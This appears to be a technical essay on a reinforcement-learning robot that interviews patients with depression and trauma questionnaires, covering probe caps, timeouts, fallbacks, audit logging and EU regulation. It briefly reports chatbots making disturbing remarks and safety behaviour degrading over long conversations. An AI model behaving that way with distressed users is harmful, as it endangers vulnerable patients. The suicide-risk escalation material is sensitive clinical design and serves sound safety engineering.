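The topic clock is best measured in the robot's probes, because a limit in minutes allows fewer exchanges with people who speak slowly. The count must not reset when the agent leaves a topic and comes back; otherwise, two permitted probes about an assault could become four.

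The Macquarie turn manager enforces a minimum and a maximum dwell, in addition to the rule layer's topic caps. Cenacchi and colleagues don't define "dwell", but here it probably means the time the robot stays on one turn.

On that reading, the two controls can conflict. Suppose a patient gives a one-word answer to the last permitted probe about an assault. The topic cap rules out another probe, but the minimum dwell keeps the robot from moving on for a few seconds. The robot can respect both by staying quiet for those seconds. The conflict is worse when a maximum dwell expires while the patient is still talking, and in that case the patient's speech should always take priority.

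One of the policy's five outputs is the longest the robot will wait for an answer before intervening, so training can shorten that wait. A clinic that wants a guaranteed minimum has to set it in the rule layer.

### When silence is a symptom

The last PHQ-8 item asks about moving or speaking noticeably slowly, and the sixth PCL-C item asks about avoiding thinking or talking about a stressful experience. People with these symptoms may well take longer to answer, in which case a short timeout would cut off patients the interview is supposed to find.

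Suppose, with invented figures, that a timeout cuts off 2% of answers from most patients and 20% from patients with slowed speech. Over 25 items, a typical patient loses half an answer on average and a slow speaker loses five. If the software records each lost answer as 0, the scores drop as well. A slow speaker whose true PHQ-8 total is 12 would lose 20% of those points on average:

12 − 0.20 × 12 = 9.6

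The expected total is now below the cut-off of 10, so the timeout alone could hide probable depression. The system should therefore record a timed-out answer as missing and tell the clinician how long the robot waited.

Neither questionnaire gives a typical length for these pauses, so the team has to measure them in supervised pilots and set the limit to suit the slowest patients, even if the interview feels sluggish to everyone else.

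The Macquarie measures, by contrast, treat "wasted wait" as an error. Cenacchi and colleagues report an average of 1.000 second for TD3, a figure they carried over from an earlier identical run. A wasted wait may be identifiable in a simulation, where software controls whether the patient has more to say, but with a real patient nobody can tell at the time whether a wait is wasted.

TD3 also achieved 0.00 seconds of overlap, but this does not rule out interruptions, because overlap normally means that two people speak at once. If a patient says "It started when I was", stops for six seconds and then hears the next question, the robot has interrupted with zero overlap. The answer clock should allow more time after an unfinished sentence than after a complete answer.

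The fallback matters as much as the length of the wait. The robot can first say "Take your time." If the silence continues, it can offer to repeat the question, skip it or take a break. On a trauma item, it should leave out the offer to repeat, because the patient may have heard the question but be unable to answer. After another silence, the robot leaves the item unscored and moves on.

### A budget of 25 turns

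If each mandatory item takes one turn, the 25 items fill a 25-turn Macquarie interview. Cenacchi and colleagues report that TD3 completed 99.3% of the required items in the main comparison and 93.5% in a later analysis. That leaves between 0.2 and 1.6 turns per interview for everything else, which suggests that few probes had a turn of their own.

If a clinic allows two probes for the PHQ-8 and two for each of the three symptom clusters in the PCL-C, the interview needs 25 + 2 + (3 × 2) = 33 turns.

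| Part of the interview | Mandatory items | Probes | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-8 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| PCL-C 1–5, reliving the event | 5 | 2 | 17 |
| PCL-C 6–12, avoidance and numbness | 7 | 2 | 26 |
| PCL-C 13–17, being on edge | 5 | 2 | 33 |

If the limit stays at 25 and the agent uses its probes as it goes, the interview ends after the first probe on avoidance and numbness. The patient never hears the last five items, the only ones about being on edge. The PCL-C's symptom pattern requires two of those symptoms, so no patient could meet it, however ill.

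The simplest solution is to raise the limit to 33 turns, plus a few for breaks, calming templates and a proper goodbye, for a total of perhaps 37. The team would then have to retrain the policy or at least test it again, because it was trained only on 25-turn interviews. If the limit has to stay at 25, the agent should ask all mandatory items and leave the probes to a clinician.

The budget is a maximum, and stricter topic rules still apply within it. For example, the earlier rule allows two probes across the first eight PCL-C items, so an agent that uses both on items 1 to 5 can't probe again until item 9.

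A session limit in minutes is riskier. At 45 seconds a turn, 33 turns take about 25 minutes. A patient who needs 90 seconds a turn would take almost 50 minutes, and a 30-minute limit would end the interview at turn 20, only three items into the questions on avoidance and numbness. It's better to end the session after a set number of turns and use elapsed minutes to decide when to offer a break.

Before starting the trauma questions, the agent should also check how many turns are left. The PCL-C takes at least 17 turns, plus one or two to close. If fewer remain, the agent should stop after the PHQ-8 and let the clinic arrange another appointment, so that the patient doesn't have to leave halfway through questions about trauma.

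### What should happen at the cap

Even a sensible cap can take effect at a bad moment. Suppose a patient has answered both probes the cap allows about an assault and then says, "There's one thing I've never told anyone." The agent's next step depends on the kind of cap.

| Kind of cap | What the robot does next | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cap | Asks the next mandatory item | Stops the disclosure |
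| Cap with a request for permission | Asks whether the patient wants to say more, talk to a clinician or move on | The patient may agree because they think the clinic expects it |
| Cap suspended by risk | Asks the next mandatory item, because the remark contains no sign of acute risk | Helps only when the detector finds acute risk |

A hard cap is easy to test and protects patients who struggle to refuse a question. But in this case the cap makes the robot change the subject just as the patient decides to trust it.

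Some evidence from other settings suggests that a sudden ending can be harmful. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, note that people who stop psychotherapy early tend to have poorer outcomes. They also cite research on crisis lines, where callers often improve during supported contact and a dropped connection can interrupt the improvement. They compare a chatbot's abrupt refusal to a therapist who gets up and leaves.

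This evidence is indirect. People may leave therapy because they are already getting worse, and a questionnaire is neither therapy nor a crisis line. Morrin and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence doesn't prove any particular chatbot rule harmful. It is still a good reason to plan how the robot changes the subject.

Asking permission fits the example best, provided that a "yes" doesn't lift the hard cap on the robot's questions. The robot could say, "You can tell me now, you can tell Dr Lee instead, or we can move on." If the patient chooses to talk, the robot listens, asks nothing about the details and passes the account to the clinician. Someone who avoids the subject will probably choose to move on, so the clinician should also see that the patient began to say something and stopped.

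Acute risk needs a different exception: a risk flag should stop the topic and session clocks so that neither ends the contact while the patient waits for a clinician. The flag must not restore the agent's permission to probe. Implementing "suspend the cap" literally might restore it, because without the cap the software allows unlimited questions.

### Long conversations and session limits

Chatbot companies have also limited sessions because language models can become less reliable as a conversation grows. Morrin and colleagues cite an analysis of over 200,000 simulated conversations in which models performed worse over several turns than in a single turn. They also describe a 40-turn test by OpenAI on suicide and self-harm. The share of desirable replies from the August 2025 version of GPT-5 fell as the conversation got longer, while the October 2025 version was more stable.

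OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations, according to Morrin and colleagues. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), the company announced further updates for risk that emerges over time. The difference between the two GPT-5 versions suggests that developers can reduce the problem, so a clinic should test the model it uses and not assume a fixed safe conversation length.

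The best-known session cap dates from February 2023, when Microsoft limited users of its Bing chatbot to 5 turns per session and 50 per day after the chatbot made disturbing remarks. Microsoft explained in *The new Bing & Edge* that very long sessions could confuse the model, and it cleared the model's context after each session. It had earlier linked the confusion to sessions of 15 or more questions, according to Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses*. Within days, Microsoft raised the limits to 6 turns per session and 60 per day, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back*.

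These numbers are a poor guide for an interview. Microsoft supported the five-turn limit with usage data showing that most people found their answer within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. That explains why few users would mind the cap, but not at which turn replies became unreliable. In the Macquarie interview, a five-turn cap would end the session after the question about appetite.

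A scripted interviewer can avoid much of the problem. The robot reads the mandatory items from storage, so their wording can't drift. The language model that scores the answers can receive one question and one answer at a time, so later answers are no harder to score than earlier ones. The risk detector, however, may need the earlier conversation to interpret a remark such as "It's like I told you before," so the team should test it late in long interviews as well as early.

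If the system clears a model's context between sessions, as Microsoft did, it must store the risk flag and the probe counts elsewhere. Otherwise, a ten-minute break could erase the record of a disclosure and reset the agent's limit on trauma questions.

The most serious cases that Morrin and colleagues describe developed over weeks or months of contact with a chatbot, often across hundreds of exchanges. A single 33-turn interview is much shorter, so their evidence supports limiting repeated sessions with the same patient more than it supports rushing one session.

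### Faults in two clinical trials

Research teams have already used reinforcement learning in clinical trials and recorded what went wrong. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) describes two of these trials. Oralytics encouraged 79 people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth well, and MiWaves aimed to reduce cannabis use among 122 people aged 18 to 25. In both, an algorithm decided twice a day whether to send each person a message on their phone, and it kept learning during the trial.

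Trella and colleagues sort faults by severity. Red faults harm participants' experience or the scientific value of the data, so they need immediate attention. Yellow faults stop the algorithm from learning or personalising its decisions. Green faults are those the team must document so that later analysis can allow for them. The researchers also defined fallbacks for each trial before it started. A good fallback can turn a red fault into a yellow one, because participants still receive messages while engineers repair the system.

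Every morning, the Oralytics system drew up a plan for the next 70 days and made it available to each participant's phone. The plan used current information for that day, partly estimated information for the rest of the first two weeks, and a 50% chance of a message at each decision after that. If the phone couldn't get a new plan, it fell back on the last one it had saved.

*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists the faults by date. The table totals them in participant-days, counting each affected person once per listed day.

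| Fault in Oralytics | Participant-days | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| The learning service was unavailable | 94 | Follow the last plan saved on the phone |
| Data on app use did not arrive in usable form | 8 | Leave the data out of the policy update |
| The service could not read its own database | 7 | Send each message with a probability of 50% |

The 109 participant-days are about 2% of the trial's 5,530 (79 people for 70 days each). The saved plan covered 86% of the 109, largely because two outages affected 23 and 24 people for two days each. A separate engineering fault, which the fallbacks didn't protect against, made the data from 7 of the 79 participants unusable.

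Both trials also checked whether the algorithm sent far too many or too few messages, and Trella and colleagues report that neither trial detected this. The problems that did occur were ordinary software failures. In MiWaves, the server ran short of memory twice, which crashed the learning algorithm and its database. The team then added an automatic warning, which went off once later in the trial. In Oralytics, the algorithm sent too many data requests as more people joined, and another component began to ignore them.

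On the first day of MiWaves, staff removed some fraudulent participants without updating the learning algorithm's list, and the algorithm assigned one participant's treatment to another. This fault is especially worrying for an interviewer because a similar error in a clinic could attach a risk flag to the wrong patient and leave the right patient without one. The rule layer should check that every component has the same patient identity before the first question.

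The fault most relevant to timeouts occurred in Oralytics. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024) explain in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* that the main controller didn't wait long enough to collect everyone's plan and then sent blank plans to some participants. The learning service was working properly, and staff discovered the fault only when their dashboard showed that few people had any messages scheduled. The team fixed it on the next business day.

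A blank plan can be mistaken for a decision to send no messages. An interviewing agent can make a similar mistake by treating a timed-out risk check as "safe" because no alert arrived, or by entering 0 when the scoring model times out. Every component should therefore return an explicit result, and the rule layer should treat a missing result as a failure.

The random fallback in these trials doesn't suit an interview. Choosing at random whether to send a message about toothbrushing is harmless, but it would be reckless to choose that way whether to ask more about an assault. The general case for having a fallback is still good. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) recommends fallbacks because monitoring alone can't keep a treatment running.

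The saved plan is a better model. The robot should store the mandatory items, the closing words, the local crisis number and the staff contacts locally, so that it can keep speaking if the network fails. But a saved script goes out of date much faster than a brushing plan. If the network fails just after a disclosure, the script's next line may be a question about appetite. The robot must therefore also store the risk flag locally and check it before every line.

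### A fallback order for the interview

When something fails, the robot should switch to behaviour that doesn't need the failed part. This order is a suggestion for four likely failures.

| Failure | First step | If that does not work | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost audio | Stop the answer clock and show "I can't hear you" on a screen | Switch to a spare microphone and repeat the last item | End the interview and call staff into the room |
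| Low confidence in an answer | Ask the patient to pick one of the listed answers | Leave the item unscored and save the patient's words | After three unscored items in one questionnaire, ask a clinician to complete it |
| Policy failure | Use fixed timing and ask no probes | Pause after the current answer and restart the policy once | Finish the mandatory items with fixed timing, or stop if that fails too |
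| Unreachable clinician | Call the second named person and start no new trauma items | Pause after the current answer and offer a break | Close with approved words and have staff see the patient out |

If several things fail at once, the system should deal with an unreachable clinician first, then failed audio, then an unclear score, and finally a failed policy. The clinician comes first because nobody else can respond to a crisis, and audio comes next because the system needs it to detect a spoken disclosure. An unclear score is much less urgent. Policy failure comes last because fixed timing did about as well as the learned policy in the Macquarie simulations.

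**Lost audio.** The Macquarie system gives each channel a reliability score and relies less on those with low scores. Cenacchi and colleagues tested this by randomly removing sound, facial and posture data. With a 20% chance of losing each channel, overlap stayed at zero and the nods became only slightly less precise. This result is useful for timing, but the system can't determine from facial data whether someone has trouble sleeping "several days" or "nearly every day", so the robot shouldn't carry on with facial data alone.

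The system also has to distinguish a broken microphone from a silent patient. It can do this by monitoring background noise, which even a quiet room produces. If the signal disappears completely, the answer clock should stop.

Three missing items can make a PHQ-8 total useless. A patient with 7 points from five items could have a true total between 7 and 16, a range that includes scores on both sides of the cut-off. Asking repeatedly would fill the gap, but it would also pressure the patient because of a technical fault. When the agent has low confidence in an answer, one request to choose from the listed answers is enough.

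To detect a policy failure, the rule layer should look for a missing output, an invalid number or values that stay at one end of the permitted range for many turns. A check for values outside that range will detect little, because the policy's outputs can't leave it. The fixed settings used as a fallback should include long waits and few nods, and clinicians should choose them before the first interview.

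**Unreachable clinician.** The clinician on duty may have to leave for another emergency during the interview. A short request on their phone every five minutes would reveal this, though it would interrupt them briefly. If they miss one, the system calls the second person straight away. If there is no sign of risk, the robot can then end the interview politely and explain that the clinic will arrange another time. If a risk flag is active, it must keep the session open until someone arrives.

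## Recording overrides so that they can be audited

The person who has to explain an override usually wasn't in the room when it happened. A clinic manager or an outside investigator may review the case months later with only the override log as evidence. The log should therefore record what the policy proposed, what the robot did instead, which rule triggered the override, what information the system had at that moment, whom it alerted and what happened to the patient.

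The log needs separate fields for the proposed action and the action the robot executed, and training needs this separation too. The log should also record which component proposed the action, because in the Macquarie design it may not be the policy.

The log should record the identifier of the rule that acted, the value it measured, its threshold and the version of every component involved. Those components include the prompts, because Lyu and colleagues found that rewording them can change how many replies a layer blocks. The log should also list the checks that passed and those that did not run, because a check that did not run might have blocked the same action. For example, if the dwell cap would also have blocked a probe that the risk rule blocked, loosening the risk rule will change nothing for the patient.

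The log should record the information the system had at the time of the override: the patient's words, the score, the system's confidence in both, the items completed and any active flags. It should keep the transcript exactly as the software received it, because a misheard word may explain the override. Missing values should be marked "not recorded", since a zero or a blank would mislead an auditor. For example, Cenacchi and colleagues note under one of their results tables that they did not log latency in that run, although target latency is one of the five values their policy controls.

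The log must record whom the system alerted, when it sent each alert, when someone accepted the alert and when someone arrived. A clinician later adds the outcome as a new signed entry, leaving the original unchanged.

### One complete record

The record below is invented. The clinic's interview has room for probes beyond the 25 mandatory items. Under its procedure, the clinic calls the second clinician before the first if the first has missed an availability check.

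| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record and interview | Record 4182; interview 0317, turn 23 |
| Time | 14:06:20.4 on the recorder's clock; 14:06:20.1 on the robot's |
| Versions | Rules 3.2; whitelist 2.1 (English); policy 5; risk model 1.8; risk prompt 12 |
| Last question | PCL-C item 12, on feeling that one's future will be cut short |
| Answer as transcribed | "Extremely. I've stopped making plans. I've sorted out who gets the dog." |
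| Confidence | Transcript 0.93; item score (5 out of 5) 0.97 |
| Observed state | 20 of 25 mandatory items complete; one probe used on this topic; no earlier risk flag |
| Policy output | Timing values 16, 7, 0.55, 0.30 and 1.00 |
| Proposed action | Probe 12B, "How long have you felt that way?", from the probe selector |
| Checks | Whitelist passed; dwell cap passed (1 of 2 used); risk rule R7 fired |
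| Rule values | Risk score 0.58; threshold to cancel a probe 0.30; threshold for an immediate alert 0.80 |
| Executed action | De-escalation template T3 and the safety question, starting at 14:06:22 |
| Next answer | "I've thought about it", at 14:06:41 |
| Staff availability | Dr Lee answered the 14:00 check and missed the 14:05 check |
| Alerts | Dr Lee at 14:06:43, not accepted; Mr Osei at 14:07:43, accepted at 14:07:51 |
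| Hand-over | Mr Osei entered at 14:10:13; the robot stopped speaking |
| Reward terms | Coverage 0.80; critics' estimates for the timing values 8.1 and 8.3; no value for the probe's wording |
| Outcome, added at 15:20 | Mr Osei found acute risk and arranged care the same day |

An auditor can reconstruct the event from these entries. The patient gave the highest score on an item about the future and mentioned having arranged a new home for a pet. The probe selector proposed an ordinary follow-up, which the whitelist and the dwell cap both allowed. The risk model scored the answer 0.58, high enough to cancel the probe but not to call anyone, so the robot asked the safety question. The reply triggered an alert 23 seconds after the first answer, and a clinician arrived three and a half minutes after that.

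The auditor can also find a fault in the escalation software. Dr Lee had missed the 14:05 check, so the software should have called Mr Osei first, but it spent a minute waiting for Dr Lee. The rule layer's decision was correct. The clinic might also ask whether 0.80 is too high a threshold for an immediate alert, since a lower one would have saved about 20 seconds here, but one case isn't enough to decide that.

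### What reward terms can explain

The reward terms are the only content that Cenacchi and colleagues specify for their log, but they add almost nothing to this reconstruction. However, if they show that the critics consistently give high estimates to the timing that accompanies blocked probes, an engineer has a reason to check whether the reward favours pressing patients.

Reward terms reflect what training encouraged, so they can't explain why rule R7 fired. It fired because a risk score passed a threshold, and that calculation didn't use rewards. The terms also can't show whether the rule was right, because neither of the paper's reward formulas has an explicit term for harm to the patient.

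It is also unclear which terms the Macquarie system logs. One formula has three:

R = αΔAcc + γSens + ρRapport

ΔAcc is the gain in diagnostic accuracy, and Sens is the sensitivity to depression and post-traumatic stress. Calculating either requires the correct diagnosis, which the simulator can have for its virtual patients but a clinic doesn't have during an interview. Sensitivity is also a proportion calculated over a group of people, so it can't be logged for a single turn. Elsewhere, Cenacchi and colleagues replace accuracy with the system's certainty about the scores. The system can calculate this certainty for a real patient, but it can also become more certain of a wrong score.

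For the ten-measure formula, the log must include the weights as well as the measures. Suppose coverage is 0.8, rapport is 0.5 and the other eight weights are zero. The same conversation gets a reward of 0.71 if coverage is weighted 0.7 and rapport 0.3, but 0.59 if those weights are swapped. The symbols could also confuse an auditor, because γ is the weight on sensitivity in the three-term formula and the discount factor everywhere else.

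The Macquarie system stores recordings for training and logs facial and voice cues for each questionnaire item as clinical notes. An investigator could replay a moment from the recordings, but would still need the override log to learn which rule triggered the override and at what threshold.

### Sampling the actions that the rules accepted

A log that records only overrides omits the rule layer's worst failures. If the detector misses a disclosure and the robot asks about sleep, there is no override to log. So the system has to record every turn in the same format, including mandatory items and waits, and people have to read some of the turns in which the rules accepted the action.

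A purely random sample is inefficient. Suppose a clinic's interviews produce 6,000 accepted turns a month, and its reviewers can read 150. In 60 of the 6,000, the risk score was just below the threshold. A random sample of 150 would include only one or two of those 60. It is better to read all 60 and choose the other 90 at random from the rest.

The random part is still necessary, because near-threshold cases are ones the detector half noticed. A disclosure that scored 0.02 can turn up only among the random turns or through its consequences. If one turn in 500 is harmful, the chance of finding at least one among 90 random turns is:

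1 − 0.998⁹⁰ ≈ 0.16

Over a year, with 1,080 random turns, the chance rises to about 88%. A small monthly sample can therefore be worthwhile, but a single month with no problems found is weak evidence that the rules work.

Reviewers can often find problems faster by starting from the consequences. They should read the whole interview if a clinician finds suicidal thoughts in someone whose interview raised no flag, or if a patient complains or leaves early.

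Reviewers need the patient's previous answer and the next few turns, since a harmful question may look harmless until the patient replies. They should judge the proposed action before they learn whether the rule layer accepted or overrode it. Including some overrides in the sample helps, because reviewers who know that the layer accepted every action may be inclined to agree. Their judgements can then also be used to measure the layer's error rates.

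### The ethical black box and IEEE 7001

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka's proposal for an ethical black box, a robot equivalent of the aircraft flight recorder. The black box would record, among other things, the internal state of the robot's "ethical governor", a component that plays much the same part as a rule layer. The paper leaves open what data to record, how often, and how to protect privacy.

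*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into a draft open standard. The box holds one record about the robot and the person responsible for it, one about the stored data, and many records of what the robot sensed, said and did. Each record has a date and time. A separate field gives the time on the robot's own clock in case it differs from the recorder's, which is why the invented record has two times.

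The draft has an optional field for a decision code and the reason for the decision, so a robot could meet the draft's requirements while recording motor positions but no decisions. A clinic should make this field compulsory and use the rule identifiers as codes. The draft also lets manufacturers define their own fields, which could hold the blocked action and the threshold.

When the box is full, it overwrites the oldest records. A box that holds 20,000 records and writes ten a second would keep only the last 33 minutes. That may be enough after a crash, when someone can secure the box immediately, but a patient may complain in the spring about an interview from the previous autumn. Overrides therefore need storage that the software doesn't overwrite.

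Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so a recorder fault should not affect the robot's behaviour. Winfield and colleagues point out that a robot that consulted its own recorder to answer "Why did you just do that?" would break this one-way flow. For the same reason, the rule layer should keep its risk flag and probe counts in its own memory, not read them back from the log. The system should test the recorder before each interview and refuse to start if the test fails. If the recorder fails during an interview, the robot should stop probing but still complete any hand-over.

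The document is "Draft 0.1", a request for comments. Its sample record names a NAO robot at the Bristol Robotics Lab and software called PyEBB v1.2, which suggests that the group already had a working version. The record is not evidence that anyone had used it in a clinic.

IEEE 7001, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems from the engineering association IEEE, defines levels of transparency from 0 (none) to 5 separately for users, the public, safety certifiers, incident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. A buyer can use it to specify the levels a new robot must reach, and an assessor can use it to rate an existing one. A high level for one group doesn't imply a high level for another. For example, the invented record would help an investigator a great deal but would be useless to the patient.

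Under IEEE 7001, a system at level 3 or above should explain its latest action when a user asks. After an override, that explanation needs careful wording. Pendse, Gergle and colleagues review evidence in *The Agony of Opacity* that people in acute distress find new information harder to process and are more likely to accept it as fact, particularly from an apparent authority. "My risk model scored your answer 0.58" would be accurate but could frighten the user. "I stopped because I want someone to check that you're safe" is a better answer, and the clinician can explain the rest later.

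Some of the explanation should come before the interview. Pendse and colleagues note that conventional care usually begins by explaining the limits of confidentiality, before the person discloses anything sensitive. The robot or a member of staff should likewise explain what the system records, who may read it and when it will alert someone. The clinic should test the wording with former patients. A review cited by Pendse and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of papers on explainable AI tested their explanations on people.

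### Tampering, access and deletion

After a serious incident, the people who run the log may have reasons to change it. The black-box draft gives each record a checksum, a short number calculated from its contents, but specifies a non-cryptographic method. The checksum can reveal accidental damage but not deliberate changes, because anyone who edits a record can calculate a new one.

A hash chain is stronger. A cryptographic hash is a fixed-length code that changes unpredictably if anyone alters the text, and nobody can feasibly find a different text with the same code. Each record's hash also covers the previous hash:

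hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, recordₙ)

If someone edits record 4182, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any later one. Someone who controls the whole log could still recalculate all the hashes, so the clinic should send the latest hash every day to someone outside the team, such as the hospital's records office. This also reveals whether records are later deleted from the end of the log. But a hash chain can't show that a record was true when it was written, or that the software recorded every event.

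The VeritasChain Standards Organization promotes a framework that combines hash chains with digital signatures and outside verification. This description comes from the organisation's own press release, and the framework's profile for medical AI is only planned. But these methods are well established, and a clinic can use them without adopting the framework.

Deleting a patient's record breaks the hash chain that reveals tampering. The release mentions crypto-shredding as a solution, in which the system encrypts each patient's words with a separate key and later destroys the key. The encrypted text stays in place, so the chain still matches, but nobody can read the words. The hash has to be computed from the encrypted text. Otherwise, someone could recover a short answer by hashing each option, such as "several days" or "nearly every day", until one matched. Crypto-shredding also works only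 if the clinic deletes every backup of the key, and a lawyer should confirm that destroying the key counts as erasure.

Different parts of the log need different access and retention. The following division is a suggestion.

| Part of the log | Who can read it | When to delete it |
|---|---|---|
| Times, versions, rules, scores and actions, under a code instead of a name | Engineers and auditors | After the legal minimum, or later if the clinic has a stated reason |
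| Patient's words around overrides and sampled turns | Treating clinician and named auditors | With the fields above |
| Patient's words in other turns | Treating clinician | Once reviewers have drawn and read the sample |
| Audio around an override | Named auditors | Once they have checked the transcript |
| Other audio and video | Nobody | At the end of the interview |

Deleting most of the audio means nobody can later check whether the software mistranscribed a disclosure that it failed to flag, but keeping recordings of every trauma interview for that purpose seems worse. The coded fields are sensitive even without a name, because 25 answers and an appointment time can easily identify someone.

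The system should log every time someone opens a record. After a complaint or incident, the clinic suspends deletion of that interview's records until the investigation ends. Anything a clinician copies into the patient's medical file falls under the rules for medical records, which often require keeping it much longer.

### Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems. It distinguishes the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which here is the clinic.

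| Article | Duty |
|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | The provider must keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months |
| 26 | The clinic must monitor the system and keep the logs under its control, also for at least six months |

According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide from the German engineering association, Article 12 logs help detect risks and significant modifications, and let the provider monitor the product after its sale and the deployer monitor its use. Article 12 doesn't mention overrides by name, but an override for suspected suicide risk belongs in a log with these purposes. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the six-month minimum for keeping these logs.

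If the log sits on the supplier's servers, the clinic might not have it "under its control" and so might have no log to keep. If the supplier then deletes its copy after six months, the clinic might have no way to investigate. The contract should give the clinic its own copy of the override records.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for many high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. The new date depends on why a system counts as high-risk:

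- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. These include emotion recognition, which could cover an interviewer that infers distress from a face or voice.
- **2 August 2028** for systems that fall under the product laws in Annex I. These include the law on medical devices, which probably covers a robot that scores people for depression.

An interviewer could fall into both groups. The Omnibus clarifies which assessment procedure applies in that case, but a provider would be wise to plan for the earlier date unless its lawyers confirm the later one.

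A humanoid robot might also count as machinery. The Omnibus moves AI in machinery to separate rules, which the European Commission must write and which must apply by 2 August 2028. These rules must reflect the relevant requirements of Articles 12 and 19. Article 26, the source of the clinic's own duty, is not among the articles they must reflect.

An interviewer that a provider puts on the EU market before the relevant date is exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Whether retraining a policy counts as a significant change is a question for the provider's lawyers. Even if the interviewer is exempt, a clinic needs a log to investigate its own incidents.

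### The status of ISO/IEC 24970

ISO/IEC 24970 is the international standard on AI system logging. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes it as a set of common capabilities, requirements and an information model, for use alongside a risk management system. National bodies voted on a draft between 18 November 2025 and 10 February 2026, according to the cover of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025).

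*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final-draft stage by 5 June 2026. DIN, the German standards body, already uses the title "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*, but still lists the European version as a final draft. The title suggests publication in 2026 but doesn't confirm it, so anyone citing the standard should check ISO's catalogue first.

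Following the international standard will not by itself give a provider the presumption of conformity with the AI Act that it probably wants. Smith explains that this presumption comes from European standards that build on the international ones. The European standard for logging will be EN 18229-1, which BSI's *BS EN 18229-1 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), dated 28 May, described as still a draft. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), the first standard supporting the Act was published in July, but it covers quality management.

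An earlier listing, iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, scheduled the European version of the logging standard for 14 June 2027, less than six months before the first group of duties begins. Developers who wait for the final text will have little time to change their software.

Teams can start from the draft. According to VDE's summary, it calls for logging during normal operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. The logs include errors, retries, fallbacks, escalation, times and component identifiers, with user identifiers where privacy permits. The draft doesn't impose a fixed format, so a team can add fields. An interviewing agent's log also needs, at least, the action that the system proposed but never carried out, which VDE's summary doesn't list.

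## Testing whether the rule layer works

A team can use an override log to explain a failure only after a patient has been through it, so the team should find as many failures as it can beforehand. Cenacchi and colleagues tested the timing of the Macquarie interviewer at length, but they never tested the rule layer separately.

### What the Macquarie team measured

The team compared TD3 with PPO, a standard method that adjusts the policy in small steps, and with the cross-entropy method (CEM), which keeps one timing setting whatever the patient does. The table gives each method's final scores, with the change since the start of training in brackets. Balance measures how widely the questions spread across topics.

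| Measure | PPO | CEM | TD3, main comparison | TD3, later analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.640 (+0.017) | 0.649 (+0.002) | 0.643 (+0.024) | 0.628 (+0.003) |
| Coverage | 0.981 (+0.067) | 0.990 (+0.001) | 0.993 (+0.085) | 0.935 (+0.032) |
| Rapport | 0.652 (+0.110) | 0.711 (+0.008) | 0.635 (+0.114) | 0.606 (−0.011) |
| Balance | 0.567 (+0.050) | 0.577 (−0.004) | 0.560 (−0.013) | 0.552 (+0.015) |
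| Pace | 0.726 (−0.070) | 0.738 (+0.021) | 0.779 (+0.051) | 0.703 (−0.049) |

In the main comparison, CEM finished ahead on reward, rapport and balance, and TD3 on coverage and pace. Cenacchi and colleagues emphasise improvement during training, and TD3 improved most on every measure except balance. But TD3's rapport started at about 0.52 and CEM's at about 0.70, so TD3 had much more room to improve on rapport and still finished lower. The paper doesn't give the number of training runs or the spread of their results, so the gap of 0.006 in reward could be due to chance.

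The last two columns are supposed to describe the same full TD3 system. In the later analysis, TD3 no longer leads on coverage and pace, where both other methods do better, and its rapport and pace fall during training.

Cenacchi and colleagues do not explain the difference. The main comparison uses "last" values and the later analysis uses averages over the final 120 evaluation steps, which could explain the lower final scores if performance varied a lot near the end. This difference in method doesn't easily explain the changes, which the team says it calculated consistently. Subtracting each change from its final score gives TD3 a starting rapport of about 0.52 in one case and 0.62 in the other, so the two columns may come from different training runs.

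The full TD3 system also had zero overlap and 100% cut consistency, which seems to mean that it ended turns at consistent points. Its results in the same table were weaker for clarification rate (9.9%) and backchannel precision (53.1%). The paper doesn't define backchannel precision, but the figure probably means that almost half of the nods and murmurs came at an unsuitable moment. The table has no figures for PPO or CEM. According to the abstract, TD3 had fewer clarification prompts and shorter waits, but according to the main text, such errors were similarly low for all three methods.

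None of these results shows whether the interviewer diagnoses people correctly. Cenacchi and colleagues list accuracy and sensitivity among their endpoints but report no figures for either. The rapport score is calculated from timing, so a high score doesn't mean that anyone felt comfortable.

### The missing comparison

An ablation removes one part of a system to find out what that part contributes. The Macquarie team ran five ablations and reported only the direction of each effect.

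| Part removed | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual replay | Lower coverage, less stable pace, more variable rapport |
| Uncertainty-aware turn manager | More overlap, less consistent cuts, less precise backchannels |
| Rapport term in the reward | Coverage unchanged, lower rapport and pace |
| Transformer fusion, which combines speech, face and posture | Slightly lower scores on all core measures, especially rapport |
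| Prosody (the melody and rhythm of speech) | Small losses in rapport and pace |

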